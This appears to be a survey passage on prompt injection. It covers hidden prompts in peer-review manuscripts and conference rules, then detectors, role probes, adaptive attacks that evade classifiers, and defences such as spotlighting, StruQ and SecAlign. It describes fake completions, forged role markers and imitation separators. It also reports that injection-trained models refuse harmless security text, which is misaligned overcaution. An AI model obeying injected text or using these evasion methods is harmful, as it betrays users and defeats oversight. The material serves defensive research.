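ICML declared in 2025 that hiding a prompt to obtain a favourable review is scientific misconduct. In the statement that Willison (2025) quotes, it rejects a possible excuse, that the prompt could harm only a referee who broke ICML's ban on writing reviews with language models. It compares the prompt to a bribe, which is wrong to offer even though the referee isn't supposed to take it.

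ICLR's 2026 rules classed such a prompt as attempted collusion. The conference can reject a paper without review, and if the prompt leads to a positive review, it holds both the authors and the referee responsible. NeurIPS (2026) prohibits attempts at prompt injection. Its penalties for collusion include rejecting all papers under consideration from those involved and informing their institutions. ICML's 2026 policy also allows it to reject every submission by the authors responsible, according to *Prompt injection in peer review*, a post on a developers' site.

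Much less is public about how organisers look for hidden text. Philosophy News quotes an author who lost a submission over a hidden prompt and concluded that at least one major conference must be scanning for them. This is one person's inference, and it doesn't establish how many prompts any such scan misses or how many honest papers it flags. Lin recommends that journals screen every submission, with checks that include comparing the file's text with the visible page.

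Publishers' rules mostly concern the referee. In July 2025, according to Lin, Elsevier and Cell Press banned AI from peer review, while Springer Nature and Wiley allowed limited use if the referee disclosed it. A ban makes hidden prompts less useful only if referees obey it. Some conference organisers now supply AI reviews. AAAI introduced an AI review without a score for every paper at its 2026 meeting. NeurIPS has run an experiment with approved models in its main track, but forbids referees to use language models in its datasets track. A dishonest author can target an official AI reviewer even when every referee follows the rules, though the organisers can control what it reads.

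### Hidden prompts that expose reviewers

The same technique can catch referees who break the rules. For its 2026 conference, ICML assigned each referee to one of two policies, and those under the stricter one had agreed not to use a language model. The organisers then put hidden instructions in every submitted PDF (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). For each paper, software drew two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, and the hidden text told any model to include both in its review. The chance of drawing a particular pair is below one in ten billion.

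ICML's organisers found the phrases in 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 referees who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked every case, partly to rule out referees who were only reporting the hidden text. ICML deleted the reviews. It also rejected 497 papers, about 2% of all submissions, because the author required to review in return for the submission was one of these referees. The organisers estimated the probability of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001.

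In ICML's tests shortly before the deadline, most models followed the hidden instruction more than 80% of the time. In the Wharton study, leading models of about the same age were almost unaffected by demands for full marks. Much of the difference probably comes from what the models were asked to do. A model can include two harmless phrases in an honest review, but it can't grade fairly if it gives undeserved marks. If so, the models in the Wharton study mostly resisted because the request was bad, and may not have recognised that it came from the essay rather than the teacher. Claude Opus 5 did much the same with the forged user messages of Edelman and colleagues. The wording may also have contributed, since the ICML organisers could test theirs in advance, whereas the Wharton researchers deliberately used simple demands.

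The method catches mainly careless referees, who upload the PDF and copy out the answer. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the method is easy to get around, and most of the reviewing took place after people had learned of it. An abstract from the Peer Review Congress describes tests of similar hidden prompts against referees who paraphrase the review with another model, ask a model to look for hidden text or remove the last page. The method also depends on models obeying instructions in documents, a weakness that other defences try to repair.

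Authors have claimed the same purpose for their own hidden prompts. One author whose paper appeared in the *Nikkei* report defended the practice as a counter to lazy reviewers, and *AI Manipulation of the Peer Review Process* describes researchers who saw it as both a trap and a protest. Lin doubts this explanation for prompts that ask for praise, since a trap could ask for something that doesn't benefit the author. The objection is convincing for the 18 preprints but doesn't apply to the letter-swapping prompt in Collu and colleagues, which leaves evidence without changing the verdict. Collu and colleagues argue that authors have a right to know whether a model reviewed their work. In its 2025 statement, ICML accepted hidden prompts meant for detection. The NeurIPS rule for authors makes no such exception, so an author who sets a trap there risks a penalty.

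NeurIPS also used hidden prompts to catch AI peer reviews in 2026, and some referees objected. The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference’s use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026) quotes Sören Auer, a computer scientist in Hannover, who thinks treating referees as suspects damages the trust that reviewing depends on. Sara Atito of the University of Surrey called the prompts a "poor mechanism" that leaves the larger problems of peer review untouched. Nihar Shah, who led the ICML effort, replied that researchers had shown overwhelming support because they were tired of careless AI reviews.

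The most concrete objection is that innocent authors may be penalised. Auer sometimes converts papers to Word documents, which makes some hidden text visible. After finding a prompt in the first of eight papers, Auer assumed that its authors had put it there and recommended rejection, but withdrew this objection to the paper after seeing a prompt in a second one. When referees asked, NeurIPS told them not to penalise the papers, but a referee who never asked might still have done so.

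## Detecting forged boundaries and where detection fails

A chat marker in a document may be an attack, an example in a manual or a quotation, so software that looks for forged boundaries can flag harmless text. Auer made a similar mistake by finding a hidden prompt and blaming the wrong people for it. Changes that help a detector find more of the disguised attacks usually also make it flag new kinds of harmless text.

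### Four stages of a detector

Suppose a conference screens everything its authors upload. The harmless files include a chat software manual that shows role markers as examples, an interview transcript with a speaker's name on every line, and a paper about prompt injection that quotes several attacks.

The simplest detector searches for an exact copy of any known role marker. It is fast, and a person can check each alarm by reading the matching string. It flags the manual and probably the paper, but not the transcript unless its list includes ordinary names and labels. It also misses markers from any template that isn't on the list, and Chang and colleagues found that borrowed templates can work.

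Shire and Kim (2026) tested a fixed-pattern filter of this kind in *PIDS-Bench*, though its patterns covered override phrases, role-play and encoded text instead of chat markers. On an ordinary test set, it caught only 3.5% of attacks and flagged no harmless texts. On 1,472 harmless texts about security and prompting, it flagged 337 (22.9%).

The second stage normalises the text before searching, which reveals markers disguised with look-alike letters or invisible characters. Normalisation can't restore a missing letter, and some markers in ChatInject still worked with 10% of their characters changed. An approximate search that tolerates a few wrong characters would find more of them, but short markers resemble ordinary code, so it would also flag more harmless text. Normalisation can also create matches in harmless text. A Japanese web page might put the word "user" in full-width brackets,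 which NFKC turns into ordinary ones.

The third stage replaces the list with a general rule that no message boundary may occur inside content. This rule is exact for reserved tokens, because the server can identify the genuine ones by where it placed them. For ordinary characters, the detector can only infer boundaries from the layout, for example by flagging any role name followed by a colon or any dividing line followed by a request. This catches unfamiliar templates and plain role labels, the most successful style in Rashidi's tests, but it also flags almost every line of the interview. It still misses a fake completion that has no marker.

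In the fourth stage, a language model reads the document and reports any instructions meant for an AI system. Given a description of how hidden prompts are typically worded, DeepSeek found 99% of those in manuscripts this way. PromptArmor, a defence of the same type, did much worse in broader tests by Geng and colleagues. Across 13 datasets, it reduced the average success rate of an attack that combines several standard tricks from 72% to 58%, and of a bare request from 56% to 50%.

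Many harmless documents contain instructions. *Defending Against Prompt Injection with DataFilter* (2025) presents a model that deletes injected instructions and describes one of the model's errors. When a user asked an assistant to add the ingredients for chocolate chip cookies to a grocery list, the model deleted harmless text from a recipe collection full of numbered steps such as preheating the oven.

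| Stage | What it adds | Chat manual | Interview transcript | Paper quoting attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact marker search | Known markers | Flags | Usually passes | Flags |
| Search after normalisation | Disguised copies | Flags | Usually passes | Flags |
| No boundary inside content | Unfamiliar markers and role labels | Flags | Flags | Flags |
| Model that looks for instructions | Fluent requests without markers | May flag its commands | Usually passes | May flag the quotations |

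A designer could exempt text inside quotation marks or code blocks from detection. The detector would then stop flagging the manual and the paper, but an attacker could also evade it by putting a forged boundary inside quotation marks.

### When most alarms are false

The damage from false alarms depends on how rare attacks are. Suppose 10,000 documents reach a detector and 20 of them contain injected text. The detector catches 97% of the injections and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless documents:

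true alarms = 20 × 0.97 ≈ 19

false alarms = 9,980 × 0.01 ≈ 100

share of alarms that are real = 19 / (19 + 100) ≈ 16%

Only about one alarm in six is real. The earlier conference example gave nearly the same result with a false positive rate of 5%. Here the false positive rate is five times lower, at 1%, but attacks are also five times rarer. Catching every injection would hardly change the share of alarms that are real. To make half of them real, the designer would need to cut the false positive rate to about 0.2%.

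Attacks on the open web are much rarer than this. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. On those addresses, the same detector would raise 12 million false alarms and roughly 12,000 true ones. The scan may have missed many injections, but even if there were ten times as many, only about one alarm in a hundred would be real.

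Accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct, hides this problem. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) trains detectors on entries to the LLMail-Inject competition, only 0.8% of which fully succeeded in the first phase. A program that predicted failure every time would be 99.2% accurate but would never identify a successful attack.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms. If it confirms 90% of the true alarms in the example and 5% of the false ones, about 17 true alarms and 5 false ones remain. This calculation assumes that the two checks make unrelated mistakes, but a manual that prints role markers would probably trigger both.

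### Overdefence

False alarms mostly affect people who write about certain subjects. Researchers call it overdefence when a detector flags harmless text that resembles an attack.

Shire and Kim collected their 1,472 harmless texts to measure it. They took 872 from public collections of chatbot prompts, choosing them by subject, and wrote the other 600 themselves. They also reformatted 333 of the texts in three ways: wrapping them in JSON, surrounding them with other text, and adding an opening that resembles a system prompt. The first three detectors in the table are their own, and they trained them on a large set of attacks and ordinary prompts.

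| Detector | F1 on ordinary test | Harmless security texts flagged | Reformatted harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word-frequency model | 0.966 | 40.9% | 79.2% |
| DistilBERT | 0.983 | 47.0% | 78.3% |
| DeBERTa-v3 | 0.988 | 38.3% | 81.1% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 0.904 | 21.6% | 45.3% |
| DeBERTa-PI | 0.804 | 80.4% | 100.0% |
| Prompt Guard 2 | 0.539 | 15.2% | 33.2% |

DeBERTa-v3 has the best F1 score, but it wrongly flagged 31% of the security texts from public collections and 48% of those Shire and Kim wrote. Prompt Guard 2 raised the fewest false alarms on the security texts, but it caught only 37% of the attacks in the ordinary test. The false alarm rates don't predict what an operator would see in normal use, because Shire and Kim chose the texts to trigger false alarms. The rates are more relevant to a security conference, where such texts are normal.

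Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In one training run, DeBERTa-v3 gave 63% of the harmless security texts a score of 0.1 or less and 32% a score of 0.9 or more. Shire and Kim tried every threshold on their own three detectors, but none achieved an F1 score of at least 0.95 while flagging no more than 10% of the public texts. The lowest average false positive rate they could reach was 22.6%.

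They then added harmless texts about security to the training data. This almost eliminated false alarms on the texts they had written, but most of the false alarms on the public texts remained. Liu's classifiers also did best on familiar kinds of document.

False alarms can become more common when a text contains several suspicious words. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) reports tests on NotInject, a collection of harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks. The guard model Granite flagged 1.8% of the prompts with one such word and 10.6% of those with three. Another model, LLaDA-Guard, flagged none of them, so overdefence isn't inevitable on this test. But NotInject's prompts were deliberately constructed to include suspicious words, and Shire and Kim's results show that success on constructed examples may not carry over to texts from other sources.

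Training the main model to resist injections can create the same fault, even without a separate detector. *The Autonomy Tax* (2026) tested two such training methods on harmless text. Models trained with StruQ refused 70% to 71% of samples containing words such as "ignore" or "override", including software documentation on how to ignore whitespace when comparing files. Models trained with SecAlign refused 3% to 7% of such samples on general subjects, but 45% to 65% of those on security.

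Technical manuals often trigger false alarms in combined defences too. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) reports that a system with several layers wrongly flagged 5.7% of harmless retrieved text, mostly text that sounded like instructions. The paper describes the trade-off as acceptable for most applications, but in the example with 10,000 documents, that rate would produce 569 false alarms, and only one alarm in 30 would be real.

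Detectors that react to dangerous subjects also miss attacks that sound harmless. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) tested three detectors on a document containing a harmlessly worded instruction. ProtectAI v2 put the probability of an attack at 0.070, and two versions of Prompt Guard 2 put it at 0.005 and 0.003. Prompt Guard 2's scores depended on how harmful the request sounded and hardly at all on where it appeared. ProtectAI v2 gave lower scores when the instruction was surrounded by coherent text than when it was surrounded by meaningless padding of the same length. An ordinary request after a forged boundary, such as the one to list the moss sites alphabetically, could therefore pass all three.

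### Comparing the true role with the perceived one

A forged boundary may mislead the model about who is speaking, but the server has a record of every message's true role. Edelman and colleagues use this record to detect forgeries by estimating which role the model assigns to the text and raising an alarm if it differs from the true one.

The first detection method was to ask the model who had written a passage. Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B attributed part of a tool result to a source other than the tool exactly when an injection there had fooled them. Repeating the question for every passage takes a lot of computation, and an attacker who knows about the check can defeat it by adding a sentence that tells the model to attribute everything to a tool. The table shows how often this method and a second one, role probes, raised an alarm in 1,000 conversations of each type.

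| Tool result | Gemma, asked who spoke | Gemma, role probe | Qwen, asked who spoke | Qwen, role probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Forged conversation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forged conversation with the added sentence | 0% | 100% | 25% | 100% |

The added sentence changed what the models answered about the speaker, but not what the probes found in their activations. Ye and colleagues had used similar probes to study how models perceive roles, and had left open whether they would make good detectors. Edelman and colleagues built theirs as follows:

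1. Software generates artificial conversations with genuine role markers, a plausible order of speakers and random tokens as the contents of every message.
2. The model processes each conversation. The researchers record its activations in every layer for eight random tokens from tool results and eight from user or assistant messages.
3. The probe learns to separate the two groups.
4. In use, the probe scores every token in a tool result. If the highest score exceeds a threshold, the system raises an alarm.

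Because the contents are random, the probe can't learn a user's style or the wording of known attacks. An attacker can't hide a forgery by padding it with clean text, as they can with average perplexity, because the probe uses the highest score in the message.

On both models, the probes caught more than 99% of the forgeries without flagging any clean run. The forgeries ranged from marker-free imitations of a user's style to complete false conversations. Edelman and colleagues counted only forgeries that the model had obeyed at least once in eight attempts. This is reasonable, since a forgery that never works does little harm, but the figure doesn't cover all forged text.

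The probe raised no false alarms in 2,156 clean runs, which is compatible with an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.14%. Even at that rate, more than half the alarms in the example with 10,000 documents would be real, provided that all the injections were forgeries of this kind. The clean runs came from agent tasks, not from manuals or papers that quote role markers. The probe may also flag a harmless transcript if the model misreads it as real messages. That alarm would at least reflect a real confusion in the model, whereas a marker search also flags quotations that the model reads correctly.

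Edelman and colleagues found that their role probes outperformed two alternatives at false positive rates below 1%. For the first, they followed the method of Ye and colleagues, which uses single messages of web text, and picked the best of more than 100 versions for each model. They trained the second to separate clean text from actual injections. The comparison with the second is a little uneven, because those probes were trained on 800 conversations and the role probes on more than 86,000. But the role probes are trained on random conversations, which are easy to generate and don't require collecting attacks first.

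Role probes detect only impersonation. They miss an injected sentence that reads like a normal part of a tool result, such as a false company policy, because the speaker doesn't change. They also can't help with a manuscript that the referee pastes into a message. Running them requires access to a model's activations, which customers of a closed model don't have. And the added sentence in the table targeted the question, not the probe, so the results are little evidence of how the probe would perform against an attacker who can test many forgeries on it.

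### Probes in a commercial system

Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 describes its use of probes to inspect tool results before the model acts on them and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. Unlike role probes, these probes check for instructions, so they may catch attacks that don't impersonate anyone.

Anthropic tested them with Shade, an automated attacker that improves its injections from experience. Shade made 200 attempts in each scenario, and a scenario counts as broken if at least one succeeded. The results below are for models that reason before acting.

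| Setting and model | Successful attempts without probes | Successful attempts with probes | Scenarios broken without probes | Scenarios broken with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, Opus 5 | 0.56% | 0.18% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Coding, Opus 4.8 | 7.03% | 2.09% | 23 of 40 | 15 of 40 |
| Coding, Mythos 5 | 0.45% | 0.41% | 8 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Computer use, Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
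| Computer use, Opus 4.8 | 7.14% | 5.11% | 7 of 14 | 8 of 14 |

In coding, the probes stopped about two-thirds of the attacks that would have succeeded against the two Opus models, but few of those against Mythos 5. They also helped Opus 4.8 less when it operated a computer through its screen. The small increases in broken scenarios are probably due to chance. The difference between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 is much larger than the effect of the probes, so most of the improvement came from the change of model.

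In a separate test with web browsers, attacks on Opus 5 succeeded in 3.7% of attempts without safeguards and in none with them. Those safeguards also included a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, so it is unclear how much the probes contributed. Anthropic gives no false positive rate with these results, so the number of harmless tool results the probes would interrupt is unknown.

Anthropic says its models score so close to perfect on most public benchmarks that the tests cannot distinguish between them. It also warns that fixed collections of known attacks can give a false sense of security.

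### Fixed attacks and adaptive attackers

The warning refers to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other institutions. They attacked twelve published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their automated attacks worked by repeatedly testing texts, scoring the results and revising the best versions. They succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

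Four of the twelve defenses were detectors placed in front of a model. The attacker received each detector's verdict and confidence score. The attack success rate was above 90% against ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor, and 71% against PIGuard. Many of the successful texts were plain workplace notes, such as a supposed policy that required deleting a file after rescheduling a meeting. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the detectors could not flag such notes without raising many more false alarms on harmless text.

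Keeping part of the detector secret didn't help much. MELON runs an agent a second time with a harmless summarising task in place of the user's request, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know about the second run. When the attacker did know, they succeeded 95% of the time, because the attacker could tell the model to ignore the injected instruction when summarising.

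Forged roles appeared in these attacks although no one prescribed them. Against models trained to ignore instructions in data, the automated attacker usually succeeded by imitating a system message. Human attackers did better on a selected set of problems: participants in a competition with more than 500 entrants together solved them all, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time.

It is generous to assume that an attacker can see a detector's confidence score, since an author can't see how a conference's filter scored a manuscript. But anyone can download ProtectAI's classifier, PromptGuard or PIGuard and test attacks on it locally. Anthropic raises a similar objection to its own tests, noting that real attackers usually don't know the exact system they face and that repeated attempts increase the chance of being caught.

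Geng and colleagues showed that a small attacker model is often enough. Their 4-billion-parameter model rewrote each injection in ten styles, making a version subtler if the detector blocked it and more forceful if the main model did not follow it. The table gives averages over the 13 datasets. The fixed attack combines standard tricks.

| Defence | Task score on clean text | Fixed attack succeeds | Adaptive attack succeeds |
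|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.74 | 72% | 99% |
| PromptArmor | 0.74 | 58% | 92% |
| PromptGuard | 0.66 | 25% | 92% |
| PIGuard | 0.72 | 22% | 79% |
| DataSentinel | 0.55 | 12% | 45% |
| Attention Tracker | 0.15 | 0% | 1% |

PromptGuard appears to stop most fixed attacks but does little against the adaptive attack. Attention Tracker, which monitors the model's attention, blocks almost all attacks, but it also blocks most legitimate work. Scores on fixed attacks also give a misleading ranking, since PromptGuard and PIGuard look about equal until the attacker adapts.

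The gap isn't always so wide. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the best fixed attack with the best adaptive attack on each of several defences. With adaptive attacks, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama 3.1 8B.

An adaptive attack may fail only because it is a poor attack. *RAISED* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents, reports that an automated attacker made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. None of its early attempts earned a reward, so it had nothing to learn from. The paper does not count this as evidence of robustness. To give an attacker a better start, *BrowseSafe++* (2026) begins with an injection already on a web page, then uses one model to diagnose each failure and another to revise the text.

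By autumn 2026, the strongest models resisted most attacks in public competitions as well. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested whether this meant the problem was nearly solved. In each of 100 scenarios, sixteen AI agents worked in teams, shared notes and tried to make a target model call a tool that had nothing to do with the user's request. The calls were mostly harmless, such as recording someone's blood pressure, so a model couldn't resist just by recognising a dangerous request. The table shows the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed.

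| Target model | Weaker attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, 150 attempts | Stronger attacker, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 9% | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 8% | 1% | 1% |

(The weaker attacker is Gemini 3.6 Flash and the stronger one is Gemini 4 Argon.)

The weaker attacker never succeeded against Gemini 4 Argon, but a stronger one with more attempts succeeded in a third of the scenarios. An adaptive test can therefore overstate protection too, and its result applies only to attackers of the same strength.

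The Gemini models in these tests ran without any outside detector. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo scenarios, Kurakin and colleagues attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash with Google's outside defences turned on. An existing public attack tool succeeded in 2 scenarios, and a version of the new attack succeeded in 6 within 25 attempts. Detection and other safeguards evidently still make attacks harder, but the two tests are too different to show how much harder.

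Gemini 4 Argon succeeded more often as an attacker partly because it was better at making the unwanted tool call look like a necessary step in the user's task. An injection like that doesn't need to forge a boundary or impersonate the user, so a marker search or a role probe could easily miss it.

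## Defences that separate instructions from content

Some defences try to make injected text harmless rather than detect it. They set a clearer boundary between the text a model should obey and the text it should only read. Each defence can be judged by whether text inside the content can still imitate that boundary.

### Delimiters around the text

The simplest way to separate instructions from content is to put delimiters around the untrusted text and tell the model to treat everything between them as data. A 2023 video course for developers, presented by Isa Fulford and Andrew Ng in partnership with OpenAI, recommended this as protection against prompt injection, using three backticks as the delimiter. Willison (2023) showed how easily the method fails in *Delimiters won't save you from prompt injection*.

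An attacker can also type the backticks, to make the untrusted text seem to end early. Willison notes that software could strip them out or choose a random delimiter for each request. But his second attack, a fake completion, contained no delimiters. It consisted of a sentence about owls, a finished summary of that sentence and a request for a poem about a panda, which the model wrote. The attack would have worked just as well inside delimiters that nobody could copy.

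*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) tested fake completions written in a small Llama model's own prompt format and found that delimiters gave little protection. The attack succeeded 96% of the time with no defence and 85% of the time with delimiters around the data. A warning before the data reduced the success rate to 83%, and repeating the original instruction after the data reduced it to 39%.

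Adaptive attacks defeat both delimiters and repetition. On AgentDojo, Nasr and colleagues found that standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against these defences, but their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against each. One successful injection was disguised as a credential check that the user's request required, so it worked without imitating a chat boundary.

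### Marking the whole document

Nasr and colleagues use "spotlighting" to mean marking text with delimiters, though the name also covers stronger methods. Their description matches the AgentDojo version that *RAISED* describes, so their result is probably weak evidence about the other forms.

Hines, Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks With Spotlighting*, introduced the method at Microsoft. They include delimiters for comparison but advise against using them, since an attacker who learns the system prompt can copy them. They recommend two alternatives:

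- Datamarking replaces every space in the document with an unusual character. The sentence from the moss manuscript might become "Readers^should^begin^with^the^table^of^sites".
- Encoding converts the whole document into another form, such as Base64, which the model has to decode as it reads.

In both cases, the system prompt explains the change and tells the model not to follow instructions in the altered text. A forged message inside the document is altered too, so it no longer looks like the real messages outside it.

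Hines and colleagues tested datamarking and encoding on 1,000 synthetic documents, each of which contained an instruction to drop the task and reply with a single keyword. When GPT-3.5 Turbo summarised the documents, datamarking reduced the attack success rate from about 50% to 3.1%, and encoding reduced it to zero. When the model answered questions about them, the rates were 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

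Datamarking did not lower GPT-3.5 Turbo's scores on four standard language tests. Encoding lowered them a lot because the model made decoding mistakes. This may also explain part of encoding's success, since a model that can't read a document properly can't follow an order in it. GPT-4 handled encoded text well on most tests. Hines and colleagues recommend encoding only for the most capable models, and warn that datamarking may not suit some documents, such as code. These were 2023 models, so the drop in scores may be smaller today.

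An attacker can get round a fixed rule for placing marks. If marks go where the spaces are, for example, text without spaces receives none. Hines and colleagues suggest choosing a new mark for every request and inserting it at random points between tokens. A five-character mark drawn from a set of 20 characters has 20⁵ = 3.2 million possible values, so an attacker is very unlikely to guess it. If the defence encodes the text instead, a simple letter-substitution cipher is a poor choice, because an attacker can write gibberish that the cipher turns into a readable instruction. Base64 makes this much harder, partly because its output contains no spaces.

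Good marks are therefore hard to imitate, but the model can still obey marked text. Google DeepMind tried a version that inserts a mark every eight characters into an email's sender, subject and body. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* reports that it worked mainly by breaking up the tokens of the injected phrases, in effect adding formatting noise to the attacker's text. If spotlighting works mainly for this reason, it may give less protection to a model that reads through noise easily. Hines and colleagues say they don't clearly understand why their method helps.

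### StruQ and its reserved separators

StruQ combines separators that text can't produce with training that teaches the model to respect them. It works as follows:

1. The application supplies the instruction and the data separately.
2. Software deletes from the data anything that spells one of the separators. It repeats this until nothing changes, because a deletion can create a new match. If the separator were "[SEP]", deleting it from "[S[SEP]EP]" would leave another "[SEP]".
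3. The software joins the parts, with reserved tokens before the instruction, the data and the reply.
4. The developers train a model on examples in this format. About half are normal. In the others, the data contains a second instruction, either by itself or after a fake completion, and the correct reply answers only the first instruction.

Each reserved token starts with the vector of the ordinary word or symbol it replaces, and training then moves the two vectors apart. When the reserved tokens started with random vectors instead, the model's answers were noticeably worse.

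Chen and colleagues tested StruQ on Llama 7B and Mistral 7B. Fake completions with copied separators succeeded 96% of the time on both models without StruQ and never with it. They also tried nine near-copies of the separators, with typing errors, missing punctuation or words of similar meaning, and none succeeded more than 1% of the time. When they replaced StruQ's reserved tokens with ordinary text but kept the filter and the training, copies and near-copies succeeded no more often. The reserved tokens therefore added little security in this test, though the model's answers were slightly better with them.

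StruQ is much weaker against attacks that don't rely on imitation. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) uses a model's gradients to search for a token string that makes the attacker's chosen output more likely. It still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. Few real attackers have access to a model's gradients, but a method that needs only the model's replies succeeded 9% of the time on Llama and 36% on Mistral.

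### Training on the wrong answer as well

*StruQ* trains the model only on good replies, while *SecAlign* (Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2024) also shows it replies to avoid. Suppose the instruction is to summarise the introduction of the moss manuscript, and the data ends with a request to list the sites alphabetically. The preferred reply is the summary, and the rejected reply is the list. Software can make these pairs without human help because an existing training set contains an answer to each instruction. Sizhe Chen is the first author of *StruQ*, *SecAlign* and its successor, *Meta-SecAlign*.

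Training then minimises this quantity:

loss = −log σ(β × (G − B))

G is the logarithm of how much more likely the good reply has become since training began, and B is the same quantity for the bad reply. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is set at 0.1. At the start, G and B are both zero and the loss is about 0.69. If the bad reply becomes e²⁰ times less likely while the good one stays the same, G − B is 20 and the loss falls to about 0.13. Training can therefore reduce the loss just by making the bad reply the attacker wants less likely, which StruQ's training encourages only indirectly.

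In the SecAlign paper's own tests, the strongest optimised attack succeeded against SecAlign 1% of the time on Mistral 7B and 8% on Llama 3 8B, compared with 27% and 45% against StruQ. Fixed attacks never succeeded. But nearly all these tests used one injected sentence asking the model to print a single word.

Jia, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks*, tested a much wider range of injected tasks and found a better way to imitate the separators. Since the filter removes exact copies, they used the ordinary tokens whose vectors were closest to those of the reserved ones. The table shows how well Llama 3 8B performed the attacker's tasks, where 1 is a perfect score.

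| Defence | Standard attack | Standard attack with imitation separators | GCG | GCG with imitation separators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| StruQ | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| SecAlign | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.46 |

Imitation separators made little difference to the standard attack on the defended models, perhaps because they roughly doubled the length of the injected text. They strengthened the GCG attack, but those results come from only 50 cases. Zhan and colleagues similarly found that on Llama 3.1 8B, the vector of the most similar ordinary token worked as well as the marker's own. Reserved separators thus stop an attacker from copying the boundary exactly, but not from finding something the model treats similarly.

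An attacker can also imitate a different boundary. The adaptive attack of Nasr and colleagues succeeded against StruQ in every case they tested, often by posing as a system message. One example began with a plain-text role label and claimed that the software expected a certain word at the start of the answer. StruQ's filter looks for StruQ's own separators, so it wouldn't remove such a label.

Jia and colleagues also found that both defences made the model less useful on ordinary tasks. Its average score fell from 0.65 to 0.54 with StruQ and to 0.48 with SecAlign. The developers had reported almost no loss, but they had measured how often each model's answers beat those of a much older model, a comparison that a model can still win easily after it has become worse.

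### Meta-SecAlign

The loss was far worse for agents. When Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) applied SecAlign to Llama 3.3 70B in *Meta-SecAlign*, the share of AgentDojo tasks the model completed without any attack fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. In SecAlign's training examples, the injected instruction always came at the end of the data, so the model had learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction was often the user's own request, and the model returned an empty reply. Wang and colleagues found the same kind of shortcut in models trained to separate roles.

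Meta-SecAlign puts untrusted text in a new message role reserved for data. In its training examples, about half of the injected instructions come at the beginning of that data. The good and bad replies come from the model itself before training, instead of from an older model, so that training doesn't change the model's style unnecessarily.

| Test on Llama 3.3 70B | No defence | SecAlign | Meta-SecAlign |
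|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo tasks completed without an attack | 59.8% | 6.2% | 84.5% |
| AgentDojo attacks that succeed | 14.7% | 0% | 1.9% |
| InjecAgent attacks that succeed | 53.8% | 0% | 0.5% |
| SEP: extra instruction followed | 99.7% | 12.4% | 4.0% |
| GCG attacks that succeed | 98.1% | 53.8% | 47.1% |

SEP is a collection of about 9,100 tasks, each with a different harmless instruction in its data. The researchers tried six forms of attack on each task, including fake completions with separators that the model had not seen in training, and counted the task as a success if any of the six worked. The 4.0% success rate is therefore good evidence that ordinary forged boundaries rarely fool this model.

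SecAlign's zero attack success rates on the agent tests are less impressive, because an agent that completes hardly any tasks will also carry out few attacks. Meta-SecAlign's unusual gain in completed tasks is specific to this Llama model, which often failed to make a usable tool call or got stuck in a loop before the defence was applied. On the newer Qwen3.6-27B, completed tasks fell slightly, from 89.7% to 87.6%, while successful AgentDojo attacks fell from 26.7% to 2.2%.

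Training the Llama model to ignore instructions in data made it better at rewriting commands without carrying them out. It did this correctly 78.9% of the time after the training, up from 19.8%. That should help it handle manuals, recipes and manuscripts about prompt injection, although *The Autonomy Tax* found that earlier models trained with SecAlign often refused harmless text about security.

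Strong adaptive attacks still work. GCG succeeded in nearly half of cases, and the search by Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate on AgentDojo from 2% with fixed attacks to 96%. Chen and colleagues say that prompt injection isn't solved.

The method also requires software that can identify the untrusted text. Chen and colleagues say it offers no protection when the model has to identify that text itself, so it doesn't cover a manuscript pasted below the referee's request. A reviewing service that asks for the file separately can put the manuscript in the data role, which makes an upload box safer than a chat window.

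### Carrying the role outside the text

Early telephone networks sent control tones down the same line as callers' voices. The StruQ paper describes how one hacker made free calls with a cereal-box toy whistle that produced the right tone. Telephone companies eventually moved the control signals to a separate channel. Hines and colleagues would like the same for language models, but saw no straightforward way to do it with current designs. Three kinds of design partly achieve this separation.

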